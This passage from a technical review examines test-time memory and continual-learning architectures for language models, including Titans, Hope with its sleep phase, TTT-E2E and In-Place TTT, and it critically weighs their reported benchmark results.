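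The TNT paper reports a training speedup of up to 17 times. That figure compares the best TNT model, which reached a set training loss in 1.12 hours, with the slowest version of Titans, which took 19.48 hours. A faster version of Titans took 3.71 hours, a little more than three times as long as TNT. A well-optimised Transformer took 0.96 hours.

In TNT, Li and colleagues also treated the mismatch between keys and queries as a defect, so they mapped each query onto the keys seen so far. Liu and colleagues later took the same mismatch as evidence that such layers do not really look things up. Without the mapping, TNT's perplexity rose from 21.0 to 22.0. This is modest support for the view that the layers do look things up, but the mapping is itself a running sum of key products, much like linear attention, so the improvement could come from having a second memory.

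A model trained with updates every 64 tokens also did worse when the updates came more often, although fresher information ought to help. Li and colleagues added a short final round of training with smaller batches, which took about 5 percent more computation. It barely lowered the best model's average perplexity, from 23.13 to 23.09.

### Nothing survives the end of the text

ATLAS uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because, typically, "no persistent learning or skill acquisition carries over" to a new context once the memory is cleared. The model's core weights and M's initial state do not change. Titans and its successors help with long input, but they are not continual learners by Hou and colleagues' standard of persistence.

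A provider could save M at the end of a session and reload it for the same user. The update would then persist, but there are reasons to doubt it would work well. During training, the rest of the network learns to use memories that start from the standard initial state and are updated on one text, often only a few thousand tokens long. The memory has a fixed size and decays, so each new session would erode what it stored from earlier ones. It also learns to store whatever helps predict the rest of a document, which is different from learning to recognize that an approach failed and try another.

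In a small experiment at Sapienza University of Rome, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model for *Titans Revisited*. They trained it on 30 percent of a collection of news articles, froze everything except the memory, and continued training the memory on new articles for 50 passes. Accuracy at filling in missing words changed only in the fourth decimal place, and slowly got worse with further passes. They suspect that the frozen parts could not use what the memory had learned. The model started at only about 5 percent accuracy, and Titans was not meant to make 50 passes over the same data. Still, the result does not support the idea that continuing to train the memory alone is enough for lasting learning. Hope, a later design from the Google group that developed Titans, changes more of the model for this reason.

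### Which claims held up

Behrouz and colleagues had said they would release the Titans code soon, but ten months later Di Nepi and colleagues still had only the description to work from. It did not specify, for example, whether predictions should use every segment or just the last, or whether the Memory as Context block could be stacked, so Di Nepi and colleagues had to guess. They used sequences of at most 512 tokens.

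The claim that the memory adds something to short-range attention held up in their test. In film recommendation, where the model has to rank the next film a user will watch, a standard ranking score rose from 0.34 to 0.44 when they added the memory. An established model that could see the whole viewing history scored 0.45. In the missing-word task, accuracy was 5.2 percent without the memory, 5.5 with it and 5.6 for an ordinary Transformer. On these measures, the memory recovered most of what the model lost by cutting its input into segments, but didn't do better than leaving the input whole. On F1, a second score for the missing-word task that balances wrong answers against missed ones, the model with the memory scored slightly higher than the ordinary Transformer (0.043 against 0.042). On one forecasting dataset, the memory alone narrowly beat two rivals, but its error of 0.49 was well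 above the 0.42 that Behrouz and colleagues had reported on the same dataset.

The claim that Titans predicts text better than a Transformer has held up less well, and the strongest evidence against it comes from the same research group. Li and colleagues rebuilt Titans for their TNT experiments and trained every model on 10 billion tokens. With 150 million weights, Titans had an average perplexity of 25.1 (lower is better), a plain Transformer 23.6 and an improved Transformer 22.4. TNT's best model reached 23.1, between the two Transformers. Titans was slightly ahead of the plain Transformer on common-sense questions, but Li and colleagues consider perplexity the steadier measure at this size. They also say that models like Titans and TNT do not yet match the best Transformers. The original Titans paper had shown a large lead for Titans. The two studies differ in model size, data and text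 length, and it is hard to say which of these explains the conflicting results.

Adding such a memory to a finished model would be more useful than training a new model from scratch. In *Titan-Llama*, Pan and Behrouz (2026) tried this in October with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. Ali Behrouz is also the first author of Titans, so the test isn't fully independent. They limited attention in the first four layers to blocks of 512 tokens and attached small memory networks to supply information from earlier text. The later layers kept full attention. They froze the original weights and trained only the added parts, about 1 percent of the total.

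The table gives the percentage of correct answers. QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about long passages, and LongHealth asks them about patient records.

| Test | Original model | Short blocks, no memory | Short blocks with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 43.3 | 23.9 | 40.5 |
| LongHealth | 54.3 | 14.5 | 40.8 |
| One hidden item, 32,000 tokens | 99.3 | 0.0 | 78.7 |
| Several hidden items, 32,000 tokens | 83.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
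| QuALITY, short blocks in all layers | 43.3 | 26.8 | 35.2 |
| LongHealth, short blocks in all layers | 54.3 | 15.8 | 32.3 |

The memory makes a large difference in the first four rows, but the frozen model without it is a weak baseline, and on QuALITY it does no better than guessing among four options. Pan and Behrouz also trained the added parts on QuALITY's practice questions, so the narrow gap to the original model there probably makes the memory look better than it is. When several items are hidden, the memory recovers less than half of what full attention finds.

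The last two rows test the memory more strictly because every layer uses short blocks, so earlier text can affect later text only through the memory. The memory still helps with comprehension, but Pan and Behrouz found that this version could not reliably retrieve hidden items from earlier blocks. The main version's good retrieval scores therefore depend on its later layers, which can access the whole text.

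Each memory network has three layers, each 64 numbers wide, so by the earlier method of counting it takes up about as much room as the keys and values of 100 tokens, or 200 with momentum. The converted model needed 24 percent less memory while writing its answer, and with five converted layers it read long prompts more than 20 percent faster. But its peak memory use while reading the prompt was higher than the original model's unless every layer was converted.

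## Nested learning, Hope and the sleep phase

Training only the memory of a Titans model further does not seem to be enough for lasting learning. The Google group behind Titans has since tried to let more of the model learn while in use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposed a general theory of models whose parts learn at different speeds, and introduced an architecture based on it called Hope. A follow-up in 2026 added a sleep phase, in which the model takes in no new text and moves recent learning into more stable weights.

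### One model, many speeds of learning

Behrouz and colleagues compare a released language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the last few minutes and life before the illness but cannot form new long-term memories. They suggest that healthy brains avoid this partly by working at many speeds, from fast brain waves associated with the senses to slow ones associated with consolidating memories.

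"Nested Learning" gives every part of a model an update frequency, the number of times the part changes per unit of time. Sorting the parts by frequency gives a series of levels. A Transformer in use has only the two extremes. Attention has infinite frequency because it recomputes its output from all the keys and values at every token instead of gradually adjusting a stored state. The feed-forward blocks, which are small networks that process each token separately and hold much of what the model learned in training, have a frequency of zero.

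On this view, each level is a learner with its own data and its own measure of error. The inner and outer loops of a TTT layer are two levels. Momentum is another, since its running sum of past gradients is a small memory. Ordinary training is the slowest level, and Behrouz and colleagues describe it as in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. They argue that training and use differ because nothing learned at the fast levels passes to the slow ones. They propose adding levels between the fastest and slowest and connecting them.

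### The continuum memory system

The continuum memory system replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. In the basic version, every token passes through the whole chain. A block with interval C keeps its weights θ constant for C tokens while it adds up the gradients of the error L on those tokens, and then changes once:

θ ← θ − Σ ηₜ∇L(θ; xₜ), summed over the last C tokens

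For a language model, L can be the error in predicting the next token, which the text itself reveals a moment later.

Suppose three blocks update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. Their frequencies per update of the slowest block are 256, 16 and 1. A user pastes in a long project history that mentions, at token 1,000, that the client has moved from Lyon to Turin. The fast block can store this at token 1,008 and the middle block at token 1,024. By token 4,096, the fast block has updated another 193 times and may have overwritten the fact with newer material. The middle block has updated only 12 more times, and the slow block makes its first update, using gradients from all 4,096 tokens.

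When a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it. Behrouz and colleagues add that the knowledge can return to the faster blocks, because the slowest level learns their starting weights. In one variant, each fast block resets to its learned starting weights whenever the next slower block finishes its stretch of text. The extra computation is modest, since few blocks are due for an update at any moment and a chip can process the tokens between two updates in parallel.

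What the model keeps after a session depends on what the provider does with the changed weights. Feed-forward blocks hold most of a typical Transformer's weights, so a separate copy for each user would take far more storage than a Titans memory. A single shared copy would mix what all the users had said.

The design has a practical advantage over most earlier ones because a developer can convert an already trained model. The model's feed-forward blocks become the starting weights of the chain, and the step size η controls how far those weights move. If η is zero, they don't change.

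### A memory that sets its own targets

Hope puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain. In Titans, fixed matrices turn each token into a key and a value and set the step size and the rate of forgetting. In the first layer, the word "bank" therefore gets much the same key in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Hope replaces these matrices with small networks that keep learning as the model reads, so how it turns tokens into keys and values, and how fast it learns and forgets, can change with the text. Only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed.

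These networks need something to learn from, and each one produces its own targets. It runs the value v through its current weights and treats the result, v̂, as the answer it should give for the key k. The update is

M ← M(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η∇ℓ, where ℓ = ‖M(k) − v̂‖²

When the memory is a single matrix, the bracketed term fades everything by α and further weakens whatever lies in the direction of k, making room for the new entry, which the gradient term then writes. A network that sets its own targets could easily drift into nonsense. Ordinary training guards against this by choosing starting weights from which the network's changes to itself help to predict text, but this prepares the model only for the kinds of text in the training data.

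The small self-modifying memory, which learns by an elaborate rule, complements the large chain, which learns by a simple one. Behrouz and colleagues also built Hope-Attention, which keeps the chain but replaces the self-modifying memory with ordinary attention.

In *Introducing Nested Learning*, a Google blog post of 7 November 2025, Behrouz and Mirrokni called Hope a "proof-of-concept" and said the wider approach was meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

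### Learning categories and languages in sequence

For the tests closest to continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, into Hope-Attention models and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. The converted models kept Llama's attention, so their results are evidence about the chain of blocks but not about the self-modifying memory.

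One test was class-incremental learning, in which new categories keep arriving and the model must eventually sort texts among all of them. The texts were requests to a digital assistant (150 categories), questions from bank customers (77) and summaries of Wikipedia articles (70). Hope had three rivals:

- Llama with the same 15 billion extra tokens but unchanged blocks, relying on in-context learning
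- elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks
- InCA, which helps the model with a separate learner outside it

Hope was the most accurate on all three datasets in Behrouz and colleagues' charts. The first rival is a good control because it rules out the extra training as the explanation for Hope's higher accuracy.

In the other test, the models had to learn to translate into English from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in their training data. When they learned each language separately, Hope did as well as in-context learning or better. When they learned one after the other, the in-context learner fell back almost to its performance before seeing either language. Hope improved with each added memory level, and with three extra levels it came close to the in-context learner's results on separate languages. This improvement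 is the strongest evidence for the continuum memory system. But the test covered a sequence of only two languages, while a worker builds up skills over hundreds of tasks.

More levels also helped with questions about patient records and research papers. Behrouz and colleagues say that performance drops when the slowest block updates more often, because its memory becomes less persistent. This is hard to reconcile with their comparison of two settings, labelled "2K" and "512". They say that 2K needs less computation, which makes sense only if the labels give the number of tokens between updates. The 512 setting would then update more often and should perform worse, yet they seem to treat it as slightly better.

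### Where ordinary attention still wins

Behrouz and colleagues also trained the full Hope from scratch on about 50 billion tokens and tested whether it could find items hidden in long texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Task | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
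| Long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| One item among many similar ones | 61.4 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Several items at once | 29.8 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 24.8 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

Hope matches or beats Titans in every row, and it also beats the other attention-free models. The Transformer still scores highest on five of the six tasks, and it picks the right item from many similar ones about four times as often as Hope. Adding more levels has not removed this weakness of fixed-size memories.

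The first two columns show that, outside the passkey test, the chain of blocks adds very little to a model that already has attention. Across texts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, Hope-Attention scored higher in eight of the fifteen comparisons, and no difference was larger than 3.3 points.

With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, Hope reached a perplexity of 14.4 on Wikipedia, against 15.6 for Titans and 17.9 for a Transformer. Its average accuracy on common-sense questions was 58.0 percent, against 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for the Transformer. ATLAS, which is missing from this comparison, had already made at least half of this gain over Titans at the same size. Hope's lead over the Transformer is also somewhat uncertain, because a similar lead for Titans disappeared in Li and colleagues' tests.

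### Why Hope only postpones forgetting

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes several limits of Hope. Passing knowledge from fast blocks to slow ones can "postpone" forgetting, but it does not add capacity or compress the knowledge. The process also favours whatever the model happens to recall, and each update reflects only the current context, without relating new facts to older knowledge.

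The blocks are most at risk when they all update together, because none stays unchanged to serve as a backup. In the earlier example this happens at every 4,096th token, since 16 and 256 both divide 4,096.

The proposed solution is a sleep phase with two stages. One is modelled on slow-wave sleep, when the brain consolidates recent memories, and the other on REM sleep, when people dream. The first version of the paper appeared on the review site OpenReview in September 2025, and the current one dates from June 2026. Behrouz and Mirrokni described the method in a Google Research blog post, *The sleep framework*, on 27 October 2026, as a way for models to keep taking in new facts and improve their reasoning with less forgetting.

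The first stage, consolidation, takes place just before a block overwrites itself. With the three blocks above, when the fast block is due for an update:

1. The model computes the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It sets up a student, which has those new weights and also a small set of fresh weights, called an expert, in the middle block. The model in its old state is the teacher.
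3. It trains only the fresh weights, until the student behaves like the teacher.
4. It applies the update, clears any experts that the fast block had gained in earlier sleeps, and switches on the new expert in the middle block.

The middle block would gain 16 experts this way before its own update, when it would pass its knowledge to the slow block by the same procedure. (Sleeping every 16 tokens would be hopelessly slow. Behrouz and colleagues use intervals of 1,000 and 10,000 in their own example.)

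Each expert consists of two thin matrices. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and an inner width of 64, it has about 524,000 weights, while one full square matrix has 16.8 million. The older weights stay frozen during this training, so storing the new knowledge cannot damage them. Behrouz and colleagues describe the model as growing, but suggest including the extra weights from the start and masking them until a sleep unlocks them. The number of extra weights is therefore limited. Clearing the experts in faster blocks frees some for reuse, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its experts to, so it seems likely to fill up eventually.

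### From a smaller self to a larger one

Distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a large one. Here the teacher is smaller, because the student also has the unlocked weights. Behrouz and colleagues call this process knowledge seeding. The student writes text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This is called on-policy distillation because the student trains on its own output.

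They found that the student then had the knowledge but used it poorly, so they added an exercise in which the student continues a passage from the teacher after seeing only its opening. A separate frozen model awards a point if the meaning matches. A second score measures how closely the wording matches. It divides the number of edits needed by the length of the longer version and subtracts the result from 1. If a 100-token continuation needs 20 edits to match the teacher's text, it scores 0.8. A continuation that differs too much scores zero.

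In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes its own training material about something it has recently read. This builds on SEAL, an earlier method that uses trial and reward to teach a model to write its own fine-tuning data. A separate copy of the model is trained on each dream, and the model is rewarded for that dream if the copy then does better on a test. Behrouz and colleagues added two steps to this method. The model activates additional, randomly chosen experts while dreaming, to mix in unrelated knowledge. It also discards most of the dreams before training on any, keeping those that seem most useful based on their gradients and a few random ones for variety.

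They describe dreaming as self-improvement without human supervision, but the reward still depends on a test of whether the copy improved. A benchmark provides that test, whereas Patel's video editor has no such test for what makes a good clip, and much of her skill lies in judging that for herself.

### What sleep added

One experiment followed SEAL's set-up, in which a model studies passages from Wikipedia and then answers questions about them without seeing the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

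| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreams | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, the part that draws most on SEAL. With one passage, sleep without dreaming gains 3.8 points over the original model, and dreaming adds another 13.2. But consolidation keeps its gain at 200 passages, while plain fine-tuning loses almost all of its own. The lead over SEAL is 2.2 points with one passage and 3.0 with 200. The larger test had 974 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a 3-point lead is suggestive at best.

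The evidence from ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, is even weaker. With a Llama model of 1 billion weights, sleep succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80 percent) and SEAL in 29 (72.5 percent). Those 40 attempts came from eight test puzzles, with five dreams for each. Behrouz and colleagues also left out puzzles that the models could not solve under standard settings.

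They tested consolidation alone on competition mathematics, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American contest, the larger model scored 73.8 percent before training and 79.2 after consolidation. It scored 75.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 76.4 after GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and 76.6 after on-policy self-distillation without any new weights. On two contests from 2025, consolidation beat self-distillation by 1.6 and 1.0 points. Without the unlocked weights, scores were 1.0 to 1.2 points lower.

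The gain of about a point in mathematics in this last comparison is weak support for the sleep paper's central claim that models forget because they run out of room. The test measures how well a model reasons after training, not what it has forgotten. A better experiment would put a model through dozens of sleep phases, with and without the extra weights, and measure how much of the earliest material it retained.

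On the three classification datasets, Hope with consolidation beat Hope without it. On Manchu and Kalamang, Behrouz and colleagues compared Hope with in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning and Cartridges, a method that trains a compact store for a given text. Fine-tuning and Cartridges each did worse than in-context learning on at least one language. Hope with three stages of consolidation almost matched its results on a single language. However, Hope without sleep had already come close to the single-language baseline, so sleep's contribution is unclear.

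Hope with sleep reportedly stayed almost perfect on BABILong up to ten million tokens. ATLAS had already handled that length fairly well without a sleep phase. All the small models, including Hope, did much worse without first training on the benchmark's tasks.

For the same number of training steps, sleep takes about four times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. Behrouz and colleagues reply that fine-tuning needs 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. This is a little surprising, because in their main results fine-tuning lowered the larger model's score on the 2025 AIME from 68.1 to 66.4. The score may have recovered with longer training. None of these experiments used a model with more than about 8 billion weights, so the computation sleep would need in a model the size of today's leading systems is unknown.

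### How much of this is new

Behrouz and Mirrokni present nested learning as a new paradigm. Of all the work on memory layers, it comes closest to the one decisive idea that the single-insight view expects. But much of it describes familiar methods in new terms. Schmidhuber's slow and fast networks and the two loops of a TTT layer already had this nested structure, and calling pre-training a form of in-context learning does not change any of the calculations.

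The description has led to new designs, however. One is an optimiser called M3, which keeps two records of past gradients, one updated quickly and one slowly. Behrouz and colleagues note that others had already built optimisers with several such records, and that M3 may be too slow for larger networks. Another design is the self-modifying memory, for which they credit earlier networks by Schmidhuber and others that generated their own targets. Behrouz and colleagues added deeper memories and a way to train them in parallel.

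The continuum memory system seems to be the most original mechanism in Hope because it lets the blocks that hold a model's general knowledge change during use, each at its own speed. TNT, from the same group and the same month, also ran memories at different speeds, but only within the memory module.

The sleep phase mostly combines existing parts, including small added experts, on-policy distillation and SEAL. Its new element is the schedule, which has the model copy knowledge into fresh, slower weights just before it would overwrite the original. Behrouz and colleagues stress that the many self-distillation papers of 2026 train models of fixed size, and they claim to have come first, citing the September 2025 version of their paper. The mechanism does differ, but the measured benefit of that difference is small so far.

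At least one researcher outside Google has taken up the idea of memories at several speeds. In *Mela*, Chen (2026) attached a two-part memory to a Transformer. One part runs more cycles of computation and keeps detail, while the other runs fewer and keeps the gist. The model combines them according to the current query. Chen cites nested learning as an inspiration and builds on the memory from Titans, but uses "frequency" to mean how many times each part runs during a single pass, whereas in Hope it means how often a block's weights change. Mela is therefore not a reproduction of Hope, and its results support only the broader idea of separating quick detail from slow gist.

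Mela's results on long input are encouraging. It predicted text better than a Transformer at all three sizes Chen tested. After training on texts of 4,000 tokens, it also kept its performance on much longer ones, while the Transformers quickly got worse. Chen has published the code, so other groups can check this. Mela forms its memory while it reads, and the experiments measure how well it predicts text, so they don't show whether anything it stored would be useful in a later session.

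## Training on the context itself: end-to-end and in-place test-time training

Titans, Hope and Mela all have memories that learn to match keys with values. In December 2025, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues proposed instead, in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, that a model continue its ordinary next-token training while it reads, a method they call TTT-E2E. Yu Sun, who led the earlier work on TTT layers, also led this project.

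### Why they dropped keys and values

In a TTT layer, each memory trains on its own recall error, so next-token prediction shapes it only indirectly, through the outer loop. Tandon and colleagues think this focus on recall has led people to equate handling long texts with memorising them. They compare a good reader to someone who has forgotten the first word of a lecture but still uses what the lecture taught.

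They tested the change on models with 760 million weights and texts of 8,000 tokens, measuring loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A Transformer without test-time training had a loss of 2.827, and adding a key-value memory lowered it to 2.818. Training on next-token error instead of key-value pairs lowered it to 2.806, and the final design reached 2.805. The new objective more than doubled the benefit of test-time training, but the final design's perplexity was still only about 2 percent lower than the original Transformer's. Liu and colleagues' experiments on key-value memories support the same conclusion.

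### Which weights change, and when

TTT-E2E uses a Transformer with sliding-window attention, so each attention layer covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. The model reads in batches of 1,000 tokens. It predicts every token in a batch, then takes one training step on the average error:

W ← W − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(W)

Here b is the batch size and ℓₜ is the error on token t. The model reads the next batch with the new weights. It needs attention for the current batch because W does not yet reflect that batch. At token 100,500, attention covers the text back to about token 92,500. Most of what the model retains from earlier text comes from the 100 updates so far.

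W consists only of the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers, because updating the attention layers as well made training unstable. Each of these layers also gets a second feed-forward block that stays fixed during use, to protect what the model learned in ordinary training. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers did not provide enough storage to keep up with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve was hardly better.

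The model treats its own writing in the same way. Once it has produced 1,000 tokens, it trains on them before continuing.

### Dynamic evaluation and the outer loop

Language researchers have long updated models during testing, a practice they call dynamic evaluation. Tandon and colleagues credit it to Tomas Mikolov and others, who used it in 2010. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) showed that a few steps of gradient descent on recent text make a network assign higher probability to the patterns in that text. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied the method to Transformers, scoring each segment of text and then training on it before moving to the next. The test remains fair because the model predicts each token before training on it.

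The weakness of dynamic evaluation is that ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they are. The weights that would improve most after a few more steps may be different. TTT-E2E looks for those in an outer loop like that of a TTT layer. On every training text, it runs the inner updates from the starting weights W₀, then adjusts W₀ to reduce the average prediction error along the way:

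L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ)

where Wₜ stands for the weights in use when the model predicts token t. Since Wₜ is itself the result of gradient steps that began at W₀, the computer has to calculate gradients of gradients.

In a toy experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed all the attention layers from a small Transformer, so that it could see only one token when predicting the next. Dynamic evaluation improved this model only slightly on texts of 128 tokens, but with starting weights from the outer loop and an update after every token, it predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

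### Results up to 128,000 tokens

The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. They trained first on web pages in sequences of 8,000 tokens, then on books at each longer length up to 128,000. The baselines were full attention, sliding-window attention, a mixture of the two, and hybrids that combined a sliding window with Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet or a key-value memory.

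The other methods with limited attention fell further behind full attention as texts got longer. TTT-E2E stayed slightly ahead of full attention at every length and processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster. *Reimagining LLM Memory*, NVIDIA's blog post about the method, reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens, but the researchers compared prediction quality only up to 128,000.

TTT-E2E's lead over full attention is a poor measure of what the model learns from a text. Most of the lead comes from the early tokens, and by the end of the text the two models' losses are nearly equal. The lead exists even before the first update, when both models perform the same calculation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention needs weights that suit the whole text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the first 1,000 tokens. The comparison with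 sliding-window attention is more informative, because sliding-window attention is the same basic design without updates, and it had the worst loss of all at 128,000 tokens.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, examined the published curves for the first 8,000 tokens and found that the lead did not grow as the model read more. The lead of their own rival method, which makes extra passes over each stretch of text to refine its stored keys and values, does grow. However, the updates should matter least in the first 8,000 tokens, because nothing has left the attention window yet.

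They also estimate that the 3-billion-weight model has to store about 1.3 GB of changed weights for each text, on top of 2.5 GB of keys and values. The total of 3.8 GB is 52 percent more than full attention needs at 8,000 tokens. By the same arithmetic, full attention would need 40 GB at 128,000 tokens, while TTT-E2E would still need 3.8 GB.

TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention at a context length of 8,000 tokens, where developers do most of their training. This was partly because standard attention software cannot compute gradients of gradients. At 128,000 tokens, it trained 1.2 times faster than full attention. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary trained Transformer to reduce training time, but they have not tested this.

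### What compression leaves out

TTT-E2E fails at finding exact details in long texts. The table shows the percentage of passkeys that the 3-billion-parameter models found, alongside the share of the text that fits in the attention window.

| Text length | Share in window | TTT-E2E | Sliding window alone | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
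| 32,000 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 100 |
| 64,000 | 12.5 | 13 | 13 | 100 |
| 128,000 | 6.25 | 6 | 7 | 99 |

TTT-E2E found the passkey about as often as expected from searching only the window, so the 128 weight updates seem not to have helped. When the target was a long random identifier in 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E found it 3 percent of the time and full attention found it 64 percent of the time. The Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet hybrids did as badly as TTT-E2E. *ParaTTT* (2026) suggests that hybrid models may fail because they learn to rely on the local window, which cannot reach a distant item.

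Compression helps with prediction because most of what makes a text predictable recurs. A novel has many scenes with the same characters, setting and style of dialogue. A training step on 1,000 tokens moves the weights in directions that many of those tokens share, which improves thousands of later predictions. A door code that appears once is only a few of the 1,000 tokens, and nothing else in the text helps predict its digits. One small step makes the code slightly more likely, but usually not likely enough for the model to reproduce it.

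The outer loop provides little training signal to correct this. Suppose that 10 tokens in a text of 128,000 depend on exact recall, and that forgetting raises the loss on each of them by 10. The average loss then rises by 100/128,000, or about 0.0008, which is less than the difference Tandon and colleagues count as significant. A model can therefore match full attention on average loss and still miss almost every hidden item.

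In the blog post, the researchers compare test-time training to a brain and document search to a notepad, which is still useful when details matter. That division is sensible, but a model doing office work would constantly need to search documents for variable names, prices and dates.

### Did a basic solution arrive in 2026?

The same post says the field might arrive at "a basic solution to long context in 2026". The researchers based this on steady trends in their experiments, which showed no sign of a limit. Follow-up work in 2026 has not supported this prediction so far, mainly because exact retrieval is still a problem.

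*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (March 2026) corrected an earlier paper that had added a store for surprising tokens to a test-time training model. The researchers concluded that even the corrected version does not learn retrieval, although during training they placed the hidden item in the store themselves and taught the model which slot to look in.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) had more success in August. Its models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, found over 90 percent of passkeys in texts eight times as long as those they had trained on. But they combine a sliding window with a memory trained on a key-value objective, the kind that Tandon and colleagues had dropped, and finding a passkey is the easiest of the usual retrieval tests. In November, *Anchor* (2026) was still proposing a new shared memory to improve long-range retrieval in models that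 combine a window with test-time training.

The forecast looks better if a solution only has to predict text well using a constant amount of compute per token. TTT-E2E did that in a model with 3 billion weights. Its lead over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights, then mostly levelled off. Tandon and colleagues therefore expect the lead to hold in much larger models, though this is an extrapolation.

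### Reusing the layers of a finished model

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR paper from ByteDance and Peking University, presents a method for adding test-time training to existing models. The method leaves the attention layers unchanged and uses part of the models' own feed-forward blocks as fast weights.

A feed-forward block first turns a token's vector into a wider vector z, and a final matrix W then brings z back to the original width. In-Place TTT freezes the first part and updates W after each chunk of text, typically 512 or 1,024 tokens:

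W ← W + η Σ vzᵀ

This is the plain additive update of linear attention, with z as the key, except that W already holds knowledge from ordinary training. The target v is a learned mixture of the embeddings (token vectors) of nearby tokens, including those that come next. So the method imitates next-token training without measuring the model's prediction error, and it needs no gradients from the rest of the network.

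Suppose a contract contains the words "Supplier Halvorsen". The update pairs the z for "Supplier" with the embedding of "Halvorsen", so when "Supplier" appears again, W pushes the output towards "Halvorsen". If the target were the current token, as in earlier methods, W would push the output towards "Supplier", which the model has just read. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this result, but they assume that unrelated tokens add nothing on average to what W returns. This assumption excludes the interference between stored items that makes plain addition unreliable in long texts.

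*In-Place Test-Time Training* tests the method on an existing model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by training it on about 35 billion more tokens with and without In-Place TTT. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of long-text tasks that includes finding hidden items, tracking variables and answering questions.

| Text length | Further training only | With In-Place TTT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
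| 32,000 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 |

The advantage peaks at 64,000 tokens and then halves, although Feng and colleagues describe it as widening with length. At 64,000 tokens, they also found gains of 2.1 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 with Qwen3-14B. The gain with Qwen3-14B fell to 1.2 when they used a standard technique to adjust its position encoding for longer texts.

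They also trained 4-billion-weight models from scratch on 8,000-token texts. At that length, In-Place TTT raised a sliding-window model's RULER score from 9.9 to 26.8. Its fast weights evidently carried useful information from beyond the window, which TTT-E2E's fast weights failed to do in the passkey test. But a model with full attention and no test-time training scored 38.1.

An outside comparison was less favourable to In-Place TTT. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) applied it to four models and compared it with the paper's own variant, TTT-NTP. The scores are RULER averages for texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

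| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT left all four models worse than their released versions. Most of the decline seems to come from the further training, which also made three of the models worse without fast weights. Ouyang and colleagues trained on only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens, while the method's designers used 35 billion, so this is a weak test of the method. Still, In-Place TTT beat plain further training on only one of the four models.

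TTT-NTP uses the model's internal state at the next token as the target. When answering a question, it also replaces plain addition with a regression that corrects for overlap between keys. With plain addition at that stage, the Llama score fell from 59.7 to 12.6. In a separate test that varied only the target, the next state scored higher than mixtures of nearby states by about five points or more at every length.

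### No test of a later session

Neither Tandon's group nor Feng's tested whether a model carried anything it learned into a later session. Tandon and colleagues scored each text separately, starting each from the same W₀. Feng and colleagues reset the fast weights after every document to keep one text from leaking into the next. Both groups still present their work as a form of continual learning or a step towards it. In *Continual Learning and Memory (1)*, Chang explains this view of Titans and TTT-E2E by saying that a model could keep all its earlier tasks in one ever-growing context and learn from them there.

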